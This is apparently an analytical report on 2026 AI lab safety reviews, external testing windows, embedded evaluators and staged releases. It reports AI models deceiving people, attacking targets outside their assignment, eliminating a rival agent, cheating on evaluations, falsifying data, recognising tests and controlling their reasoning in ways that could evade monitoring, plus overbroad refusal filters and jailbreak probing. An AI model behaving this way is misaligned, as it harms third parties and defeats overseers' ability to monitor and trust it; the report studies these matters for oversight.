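A review tied to a launch also comes too late for risks inside the company. Staff may use a model for weeks before its release, as with Mythos Preview, or use one the company doesn't plan to release, like Model 2.

Anthropic began to change its approach in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed all the models the company had deployed that summer and found a very low, but not negligible, risk that their unauthorised actions would contribute to a catastrophe. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a new model had crossed its research threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Its new policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months that covers its models together. System cards still accompany launches. Anthropic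 must also publish an extra analysis within 30 days if it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already covered.

METR had also tested this kind of review in early 2026, when it assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) called periodic assessment of a whole company "much more promising" for judging misalignment than assessing one model at its launch. Misalignment is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

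On 14 August, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, a 186-page document, and raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". In one controlled experiment, Mythos 5 shut down a competing AI agent, according to the Japanese article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (ITmedia, 2026). *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) explains that Anthropic also raised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low", after finding an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The gap shows why regular reviews after launch are useful, since a review before launch cannot detect a safeguard that fails afterwards.

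Periodic reports have the disadvantage of being out of date when they are published. The August report covered models as of 15 July, which was 30 days before publication and the longest gap the policy allows. Anthropic had introduced that allowance only on 8 July. The report therefore did not have to cover Opus 5, released on 24 July.

Outside reviewers have agreed with Anthropic's overall risk ratings more than with its reasons for them. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR and dated 20 October, concluded that the misalignment risk had probably been low in July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training.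 The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If METR is right, the low rating will not automatically carry over to more capable models. By the date of the review, Anthropic had released five more models. The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

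METR had far more access for a second review, published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR said that the public report "overall understates" how much Anthropic's development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

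Anthropic's policy requires a full, public external review when a heavily redacted report covers a model past the research threshold. Anthropic decides whether a model is past that threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review of all or part of a report, but that review may be private.

McCandlish replied to METR's November findings, not to the October criticism of the misalignment section. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as necessary. According to ETV Bharat, he also said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing, including where the company stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy.

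## Testing time when releases are frequent

Anthropic released eight models between 9 June and 9 November 2026, an average of one every 22 days. Each model's review time, from the start of its pre-release safety tests to the decision on release, could have been longer than 22 days, because a lab can test more than one model at a time. A lab can therefore release models more often without shortening any model's review.

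### Four models in review at once

A third number links the release rate to the review time: how many models the lab has in review.

average number of models in review = releases per day × days per review

By Little's law, from queueing theory, the long-run average number of models under review equals the average review time divided by the average time between releases. This holds whatever order the models finish in. If every review takes 56 days and the lab releases a model every 14 days, the lab is reviewing an average of 56 ÷ 14 = 4 models at once. The day after a launch, it is one day into reviewing a new model and 15, 29 and 43 days into reviewing three others.

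A lab with enough staff for only two 56-day reviews at a time can release a model every 28 days at most. To release one every 14 days, it would have to finish each review in 28 days. Outsiders see only the release rate, so they can't work out the review time unless the lab also discloses how many models it is testing. That number includes models the lab tests and then keeps for its own use, which have no launch date.

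A shortage of chips is probably not the main obstacle to running four reviews at once. OpenAI estimated that one part of its automated attack testing of GPT-6 Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. That is about 150 chips running continuously for eight weeks, or 600 for four models. The estimate leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. But even ten times as much computing would take about 6,000 chips, around 1% of the 500,000 or so that OpenAI had in late 2025.

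It is harder to add skilled people. In one test of Astra, OpenAI's experts supervised the model while it attacked a browser for 29 hours, then for another 12 hours after they found that the first target lacked some of the usual protections. Related models need less testing. OpenAI skipped the tests for Critical biological ability on GPT-6 Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the High level.

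Outside testers may be the scarcest resource, because the same few groups work with several labs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 30 launches in the 339 days to 5 December. If METR spent four weeks on each, it would be testing two or three at once on average (30 × 28 ÷ 339 ≈ 2.5).

### How long the tests have taken

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. People involved in testing told the newspaper that GPT-4 had gone through six months of evaluation, while some testers were getting less than a week with o3, a forthcoming reasoning model. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well.

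The disclosed dates support part of that report. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before it launched GPT-4, according to miclchen. For o3, METR's work lasted 15 days by OpenAI's count and three weeks by METR's own. Both figures are much shorter than GPT-4's testing but longer than a few days, so not every tester was held to the shortest periods.

The table gives some later examples, most of them from miclchen's list. The Astra figure is from the Astra system card. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, UK AISI is the British AI Security Institute, SecureBio is a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Apollo Research tests models for deception.

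| Model | Days since the previous model in its line | Outside tester | Time disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Aug 2025 | – | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sept 2025 | 130 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Nov 2025 | 111 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | 73 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5, Apr 2026 | 49 | SecureBio | 8 days |
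| GPT-6 Astra, Sept 2026 | 56 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

These testing periods are probably short because labs hand a model over to testers only when it is nearly finished and then want to launch it soon afterwards. Frequent releases don't explain them, since the gaps between releases were much longer. UK AISI had three working days to test Opus 4.6, which came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. Apollo had three days to test Astra, which came out 56 days after GPT-5.6 Sol.

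METR's testing time grew from six days with o1-preview in 2024 to seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and three weeks with GPT-5 that summer, while UK AISI's time with Opus models fell sharply from one release to the next. The sample is too small to show an industry-wide trend.

But these periods are short by the field's own standards. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests of the most serious risks. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. Every 2026 period in the table is less than half that long.

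Short testing periods sometimes produce no useful result. Apollo received one version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another on 26 January, before the launch on 5 February. It declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

A lab's internal review can last much longer than outsiders' access. OpenAI's review of Astra took at least 26 days, from the first warning on 6 August to the Critical rating on 1 September. Labs rarely publish enough dates for even this rough calculation.

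Outside testers can also lose access altogether. Anthropic did not let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, the first time it had left the institute out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar American organisations got access. Ticong (2026), citing the Financial Times in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, writes that the decision caused concern inside the British government.

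Earlier in the summer, Anthropic temporarily stopped all outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It had found three cases in 141,006 test runs in which Claude models reached real organisations' live systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with the testing company Irregular that left test machines connected to the internet. It resumed the tests with new requirements for outside organisations, Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports. Safe tests of a strong hacking model need careful preparation, which takes up part of an already short testing period.

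### What outside testers found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published results from several outside groups in Astra's system card. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol where the testers made that comparison.

| Tester | What it tested | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Attacks on targets outside the assignment, in simulated hacking tasks | Astra: 60 of 499 runs; 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly | Astra often suspected a simulation |
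| UK AISI | Maths without written reasoning, by the time the problems take people | Astra: 30.9 minutes; Sol: 3.6 | Astra may have seen some problems in training |
| Apollo Research | Falsifying data in a simulated research job | Astra: 17 of 10,000 runs; Sol: 36 of 100 | Three days of testing |
| Irregular | Hacking real software and hardware | Astra: 86 of 226 challenges; Sol: 34 | No success on fully hardened targets |
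| Gray Swan | Malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads | Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time; Sol: 27.0% | A fixed set of 1,810 attacks |
| SecureBio | Refusing harmful biology requests | Astra: 82.9%; Sol: 66.2% | Astra also refused more harmless requests |

UK AISI's hacking simulation was the most useful of these because it revealed a problem that OpenAI's own test had missed. In OpenAI's test, Astra never attacked a planted system outside its assignment. UK AISI instead gave it hard tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 12% of runs where the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra targeted outsiders. For example, it wrote malicious code for open-source projects and invented identities to deceive their developers. The simulation used no real network.

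It is unclear how far this predicts real behaviour. Astra often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in it. If it attacked only when it knew nobody would be harmed, the result would be much less worrying. But other companies' models had caused security incidents after wrongly describing parts of a real environment as simulated. UK AISI was running further experiments to find out.

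Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way, given the three-day limit and how often Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under test. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, and Astra mentioned the possibility in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting.

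Irregular and OpenAI reached different conclusions about Astra's hacking ability, probably because they gave it different resources. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, whereas OpenAI's experts saw Astra break into a hardened browser and an operating system. OpenAI let Astra run for many hours with up to 64 helper agents. A lab relying only on the outside test might have rated Astra too low.

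UK AISI also found that Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. This ability would make it easier for a model to hide its plans. UK AISI did not have time to finish testing how well people could monitor Astra during long tasks, so it made no claim about whether the model would evade monitoring.

### How the system card changed after launch

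OpenAI revised Astra's card three times in the month it launched the model. On 9 September it added the caution about its alignment tests, clarified which tests it had built after training, and removed a chart comparing how often models reason about being graded. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, because it had run the test with the wrong settings. It also replaced some alignment tests with updated versions.

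The new versions of the tests changed the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Its rate of attempted attacks in the test with the planted system rose from 55.4% to 59.6%. In another test, the rate at which it tried to get around a blocked command rose from 5% to 7.3%. Neither change affects the comparison with Astra, which scored zero on both tests. But anyone comparing Sol's scores from the two versions could wrongly conclude that the model had changed.

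The revisions did not change Astra's risk rating, and OpenAI listed them publicly with dates. Its leadership had also based the launch decision on a longer internal report. Still, customers had the model for 19 days before the card showed the correct medical scores.

### Testing an earlier version of the model

Testers who start early usually have to test an unfinished model. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 than the one OpenAI released, and Apollo tested a "near-final" Astra. Labs can continue post-training after handing over a snapshot, so the released model may behave differently from the one tested.

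OpenAI found that Astra's control over its written reasoning increased over the course of reinforcement learning, so a test on an early snapshot would have made the model look easier to monitor than it was. Tests of knowledge are probably less sensitive to the last weeks of training, though OpenAI's results don't confirm this.

Waiting for the finished model avoids this problem but leaves less time before launch. A lab can instead give testers an early snapshot for the slow work, then the final version for a shorter check. This works only if the testers can repeat their main experiments quickly and the lab will wait for the results. It can still fail, as it did with Opus 4.6, when Apollo received two versions in three days and couldn't finish its testing.

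According to METR (2026), OpenAI gave it the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version with fewer safeguards, and access to the model's full written reasoning. That is better access than most testers report. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's findings before publication. METR understood informally that they would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

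### Results that arrive after the next model

On 8 May, METR published its review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. The review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By then, Opus 4.6 had been available for 92 days, and Anthropic had released three more models, including the much stronger Mythos Preview.

Part of the delay came from the depth of the work. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. At Anthropic's 2026 pace of about one model every 26 days, a review that takes three months will come out three or four models late.

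Late reviews are still useful because they can expose faults in methods that the lab will probably use on its next model, but they cannot affect the launch of the model they cover. METR's work on GPT-5 could have affected that model's launch, because METR sent OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August 2025, six days before the release.

### Tests that new models have outgrown

A test stops being useful for comparing models once they all get nearly everything right. Astra got a perfect ExploitBench score even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI has retired two older hacking tests for this reason and is considering retiring two biology tests.

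*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes the same problem for tests in which a model must answer without writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 such tests, while GPT-5.5 had reached that level on four. The post estimates that the tasks Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning are roughly eight minutes to an hour long. UK AISI's estimate of 30.9 minutes falls within that range, but the range is too wide to help much in judging the next model.

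METR has the same difficulty with long software tasks. It measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Only five of its 228 tasks would take that person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. One more success among those five raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

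GPT-5.6 Sol made the measurement even less certain by cheating. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

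METR did not consider any of these measurements robust. Based mainly on OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. So the conclusion that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement rested only partly on METR's own test.

Replacing an outgrown test takes time. For Astra, OpenAI introduced three biology tests based on unpublished laboratory data and surveyed 14 outside experts to help set the passing scores, which it still calls preliminary. New tests can also contain mistakes. OpenAI dropped one older test partly because some versions of its models had worked out from a variable name in the test's files how many answers were correct.

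Uncertain results need not delay a release if the lab assumes the worst. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution, without waiting for laboratory studies that might have lowered the rating. This speeds up the review without making it less safe, provided the safeguards for the higher level work. Assuming the worst cannot show that a model is below the highest level, because that requires tests hard enough that a safer model would fail them and a dangerous one would pass.

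### Longer tests and evaluators inside the company

The simplest remedy is to give outside testers the 20 working days that the standards call for, or about 28 calendar days. Anthropic released a model about every 22 days between June and November, so an average of 1.3 models would have been in outside testing at once (28 ÷ 22). If testing started only when a model was finished, each launch would come up to four weeks later, but Anthropic could still release as many models a year. The testers would be under more strain than the lab, but they could reduce it by saving the full period for models that are clearly more capable than earlier ones.

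More testing time before a launch would not solve every problem. METR thought it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. METR warned that if a later model misbehaved much less, it might have become safer or might have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later OpenAI reported that Astra misbehaved less than Sol and was harder to monitor. This is the situation METR had described, though it does not show that Astra is hiding anything. METR argued that a traditional test before launch cannot show which explanation is right, because testers would need deep access to the lab's internal systems.

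In a small trial of access inside an AI company, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR (2026) wanted to use the exercise to work out how to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. METR also had more access and editorial independence than in earlier work when it assessed four companies in the spring, an assessment not tied to any launch. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but not ones that would be hard to shut down.

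On 15 October Anthropic announced a larger version of the idea. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to redactions without revealing what they cover.

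Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three levels of access:

- Testers at the first level do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report.
- Testers at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.
- METR, at the third level, has access like an employee's and similar publication rights to the second.

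Embedded evaluators can examine new versions of a model as the lab produces them and can start long before a launch, which could deal with two of the problems described above. They would still need harder tests, and the announced terms don't let them delay a release.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, who welcomed the step but objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared the arrangement to bank examiners working inside large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of practice behind them. The objection is fair if METR tries to check every launch, because six people who spent four weeks on each Anthropic model would have time for little else. They could do more by examining the monitoring and safeguards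 that all the models share.

The other concern is independence, because Anthropic chooses its own evaluators. METR takes no money from Anthropic or other AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, so it has less reason than a paid auditor to please Anthropic. But METR depends on Anthropic for access, which Anthropic has granted voluntarily. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish.

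Closer access may already have helped METR. Its November review of Anthropic's acceleration drew on far more access than the October review of misalignment did. But because of the redactions, outsiders have to take much of the November review on trust. As of mid-October, OpenAI had not yet presented a plan for its own embedded evaluators.

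## Releasing in stages: previews, vetted users and split versions

Testing seldom shows for certain whether a strong model is safe to sell to everyone. A lab that is unsure can use a staged release, giving some people access to the model, or to its most dangerous abilities, before others. It then widens access as its safeguards improve or the danger decreases.

| Form of staging | What the developer holds back | Example |
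|---|---|---|
| Smaller versions first | The largest size of the model | GPT-2, 2019 |
| Restricted access first | The whole model, from all but chosen users | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
| Split versions | Certain abilities, from all but chosen users | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |

### GPT-2 and the smaller-first release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, in February 2019. It published only a weaker version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news. It released larger versions from May and the full model in November, 264 days after the announcement. By then the feared harms had not appeared and other developers had alternatives, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

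Holding back the largest size made sense for GPT-2 because OpenAI was publishing the weights. Once people had downloaded a version, OpenAI could not control what they did with it, so it could only choose which size to publish and when. The engineer Chip Huyen doubted that the delay had been useful, "because the work is very easily replicable", but thought it might set a precedent.

For several years, labs generally tested a model, added protections and released it without staging the release. They had begun to sell access through apps and APIs while keeping the weights on their own computers, which let them put safeguards around even their largest models.

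### The Mythos class, February to June 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff get an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 26 March | Fortune (2026) reports on a leaked draft of the launch post, with a plan to give defenders "a head start" |
| 7 April | Anthropic opens Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted users |

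Mythos Preview was much better at hacking than earlier Claude models. It found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. That search took 1,000 runs and cost about $20,000 in computing, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. In a test on the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview wrote a working attack 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test left out several of Firefox's layers of defence, and most successes used the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed.

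About 50 organisations got the preview. Eleven of them, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, joined Project Glasswing and used the model to find and fix flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's frontier red team, indicated in Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* that the company had already let an even smaller group use the model. This supports the claim that some customers had Mythos Preview before 7 April, though it doesn't show when their access began.

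Anthropic confirmed in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

On 9 June, Anthropic replaced the preview with a newer model in two versions. Glasswing partners could move to Mythos 5, which has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, at less than half the preview's price. Everyone else got Fable 5. Anthropic also planned to give selected biologists a version without the biology safeguards that kept the cybersecurity ones, so vetting applies to one subject at a time. Anthropic had no clear timeline for opening Mythos 5 to more users, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. A US government directive later led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 temporarily.

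The length of the delay depends on the starting date. *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei put it at February to June, which headlines rounded to four months. Fable 5 launched 105 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview and 63 days after the restricted preview. Both counts start with one model and end with another, because Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale.

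### How Fable 5 passes requests to a weaker model

The classifiers that set Fable 5 apart from Mythos 5 work in stages. For cybersecurity, Anthropic describes the process in the system card roughly as follows:

1. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal signals, screens all traffic.
2. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model examines it. Anthropic's system combines the two verdicts and decides whether to block Fable's answer.
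3. In Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the app tells the user. In the API, the request fails with a stated reason unless the developer has set up a fallback.

Classifiers also watch for biology and chemistry requests and for outsiders' attempts to distil Claude into a competing model.

In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The classifiers also hinder legitimate security workers, whose requests often look the same as an attacker's. In a later run of the Firefox test, Mythos 5 wrote a working attack in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so a defender whom Anthropic has not vetted loses most of the newer model's ability. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 for this work, but even with that model users must join a verification programme.

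The biology filter is broader still. Anthropic used to block only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but by June it was no longer sure this was enough. In one exercise, six teams used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists did better than all three teams with specialists, which suggests the model made up for the missing expertise, though six teams is a small sample. Anthropic therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests, including ordinary research, to Opus 4.8.

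The classifiers were triggered in a small share of sessions, but that share is an average over all users, and a virologist could trigger them far more often than an accountant. The figure also includes both harmful and harmless requests. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called Fable a "super exciting release" but found its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

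Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad filters to release Fable sooner, a tradeoff that a launch date alone can't show. If it had waited for more precise filters, Fable would have come out later but been more useful to scientists from the start.

### Why Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days

When it released Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who use them through another company's cloud. An attacker can split a forbidden job into many requests that each look harmless, and a classifier that checks one exchange at a time may miss the pattern. The records let Anthropic look for such attacks, investigate new jailbreaks and find where its filters block legitimate work.

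Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on this data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The rule is still a problem for a company whose contracts forbid suppliers to store its data. OpenAI did not require retention for GPT-6 Astra, and let eligible API customers use the model with no data retained.

### Hidden limits on AI research

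Fable 5 had one more restriction at launch. When Anthropic's system detected a request about building frontier AI, such as designing a pretraining pipeline or the chips to run it, it deliberately weakened the answer without telling the user, and the answer still looked normal. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the possible methods included altering the prompt and steering the model's internal signals.

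Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said it worried that Fable would speed up rival developers with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that the classifiers would stop the people most willing to break that rule.

Researchers found the passage in the 319-page system card within hours. The policy analyst Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for others.

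Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised. Flagged requests now go visibly to an Opus model, as they do for cybersecurity. The company's explanation, reprinted in Willison's (2026) *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was again about speed. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes longer, whereas a hidden safeguard can be narrower and ready sooner.

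The reversal fixed the worst fault, which was that researchers who didn't know an answer had been weakened might trust a bad result or misjudge the model. But the restriction remains, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it. The restriction is harder to defend than the limits on hacking because it also protects Anthropic's business, whatever the motive. Anthropic announced vetted access for security workers and biologists but none for AI researchers.

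### GPT-6 Astra's rollout by customer group

OpenAI slowed Astra's release in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so most of the delay came before the launch rather than between stages. Access expanded within days of the launch.

| Customers | Access to Astra |
|---|---|
| Organisations in Daybreak Access, an OpenAI programme | From 3 September |
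| ChatGPT Plus, Pro and Business subscribers; API developers | Over the following days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Over the following days, but off until the customer's administrator turned it on |
| Microsoft Foundry customers | Through a limited-access programme at first |
| Amazon Bedrock customers | General availability on 8 September |
| Users of the most advanced hacking functions | A small group of testers first, then a programme called Daybreak Blue |

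The order of the main groups comes from Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and OpenAI's launch page. Microsoft announced the Foundry programme, and AWS's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) gives the Bedrock date.

Anthropic's restricted stage lasted 63 days and OpenAI's lasted about five. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, kept the strongest hacking abilities for vetted users after everyone else had the model. It did this by giving customers different permissions rather than selling two named products. Standard Astra would review code for security flaws and write fixes, but it would refuse to write a working attack to prove that a flaw was real. Users get a refusal when Astra declines a request, whereas a weaker model usually answers when Fable declines.

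The test scores OpenAI and Anthropic publish can mislead customers who don't have special access. OpenAI notes that the Astra scores in one of its hacking charts reflect Daybreak Blue access, not the standard product, and Anthropic measured Mythos 5 with its safeguards off.

### Whether defenders gain time

The argument for releasing a model with strong hacking skills in stages depends on defenders using the extra time to fix flaws, safeguards keeping the dangerous abilities from everyone else in the meantime, and no rival soon selling an equally strong model without limits. If any of these conditions isn't met, the delay keeps a useful model from customers and adds little safety.

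Defenders need extra time because they must find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them, while attackers need only one unfixed flaw. By April, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, and 99% of them were still unfixed. Releasing the model to everyone then would have let attackers use it to search for the same flaws.

Only about 50 organisations took part, and no hospital or small business could use the model to check its own systems. There was still good reason to start with the chosen organisations, because they maintain operating systems, browsers and cloud services that hospitals and small businesses depend on. A repair to Linux, for example, protects everyone who installs it. But this approach does nothing for specialised software that Glasswing's partners neither make nor use.

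Restrictions also hinder defenders directly. OpenAI acknowledged that limits on Astra would block some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Vetted-access programmes are supposed to solve this, and how well they do so depends largely on how quickly labs approve people.

Amodei wrote in October that the delay let many companies secure their systems before such models became widely available. He gave no figures, so it is hard to say how much protection it provided. The head start continued past 9 June and lasts as long as the filters keep attackers from using Fable's hacking ability and no one else offers the same ability freely.

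### Whether the safeguards hold

A single jailbreak that worked on every kind of request would give the public what Anthropic reserves for vetted partners. Outsiders invited by Anthropic searched for one for more than 1,000 hours and found none, but the British AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief period of testing. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks. It aims to make them so slow and expensive that it can spot them before people use them widely, which is also a reason for the 30-day records.

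This is a reasonable standard against ordinary criminals but a weaker one against a state, which could steal the weights and run the model without safeguards. Anthropic judged that a sophisticated, well-funded state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of obtaining Mythos 5's unprotected biology abilities. Staging does little to reduce that danger, because a model can be stolen before its developer releases it.

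### Whether rivals catch up

In April, Graham expected other companies to match Mythos Preview in six to 18 months. Some critics thought OpenAI had done so in 16 days with GPT-5.5, released on 23 April. According to Epoch AI, sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests without causing a catastrophe. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* pooled several such tests and put Mythos Preview only about three weeks ahead of the existing trend.

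The gap between the two models was much wider in turning flaws into attacks. ExploitBench breaks that process into steps and measures the share a model completes. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview completed 69% and GPT-5.5 completed 34%. The sceptics' case is therefore good for finding flaws but poor for exploiting them, which is the more dangerous skill. Because GPT-5.5 was weaker at exploitation, the absence of a catastrophe after its release is weak evidence about the risk from Mythos.

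Even so, Graham was too optimistic. GPT-5.6 Sol became generally available on 9 July, 93 days after the Mythos preview. It scored 78.5% on ExploitBench in OpenAI's own tests, and Mythos 5 scored 78% in Anthropic's. The companies ran the test separately, so the match is approximate, but Mythos's lead in this skill seems to have lasted about three months. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits.

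The delay can still be useful if a rival catches up, because it only has to last long enough for defenders to make the most important repairs. Its value also depends on how the rival releases its own model. OpenAI sold Sol with safeguards, and Axios had reported in April that OpenAI planned to give a Mythos-like model only to a small group of companies. Anthropic's restraint would have achieved much less if OpenAI had sold the same ability without limits.

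### The charge that scarcity is marketing

Some critics doubt that danger was the real reason for the delay. Calling a model "too dangerous to release" flatters the product, and people had already called the GPT-2 decision a publicity stunt in 2019. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that outsiders cannot verify a company's delays when the company supplies all the dates. Simon Willison agreed that such talk is "a great way to build buzz" but thought Anthropic's caution was probably warranted in this case.

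Understanding AI offered two other commercial explanations. Anthropic may not have had enough chips to serve Mythos Preview widely, since a leaked draft called it "very expensive for us to serve". It may also have wanted to keep competitors from studying its best model. In his October reply to critics, which thezvi reprinted, Amodei wrote that releasing the model to everyone would have been "much more economically rational" and that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

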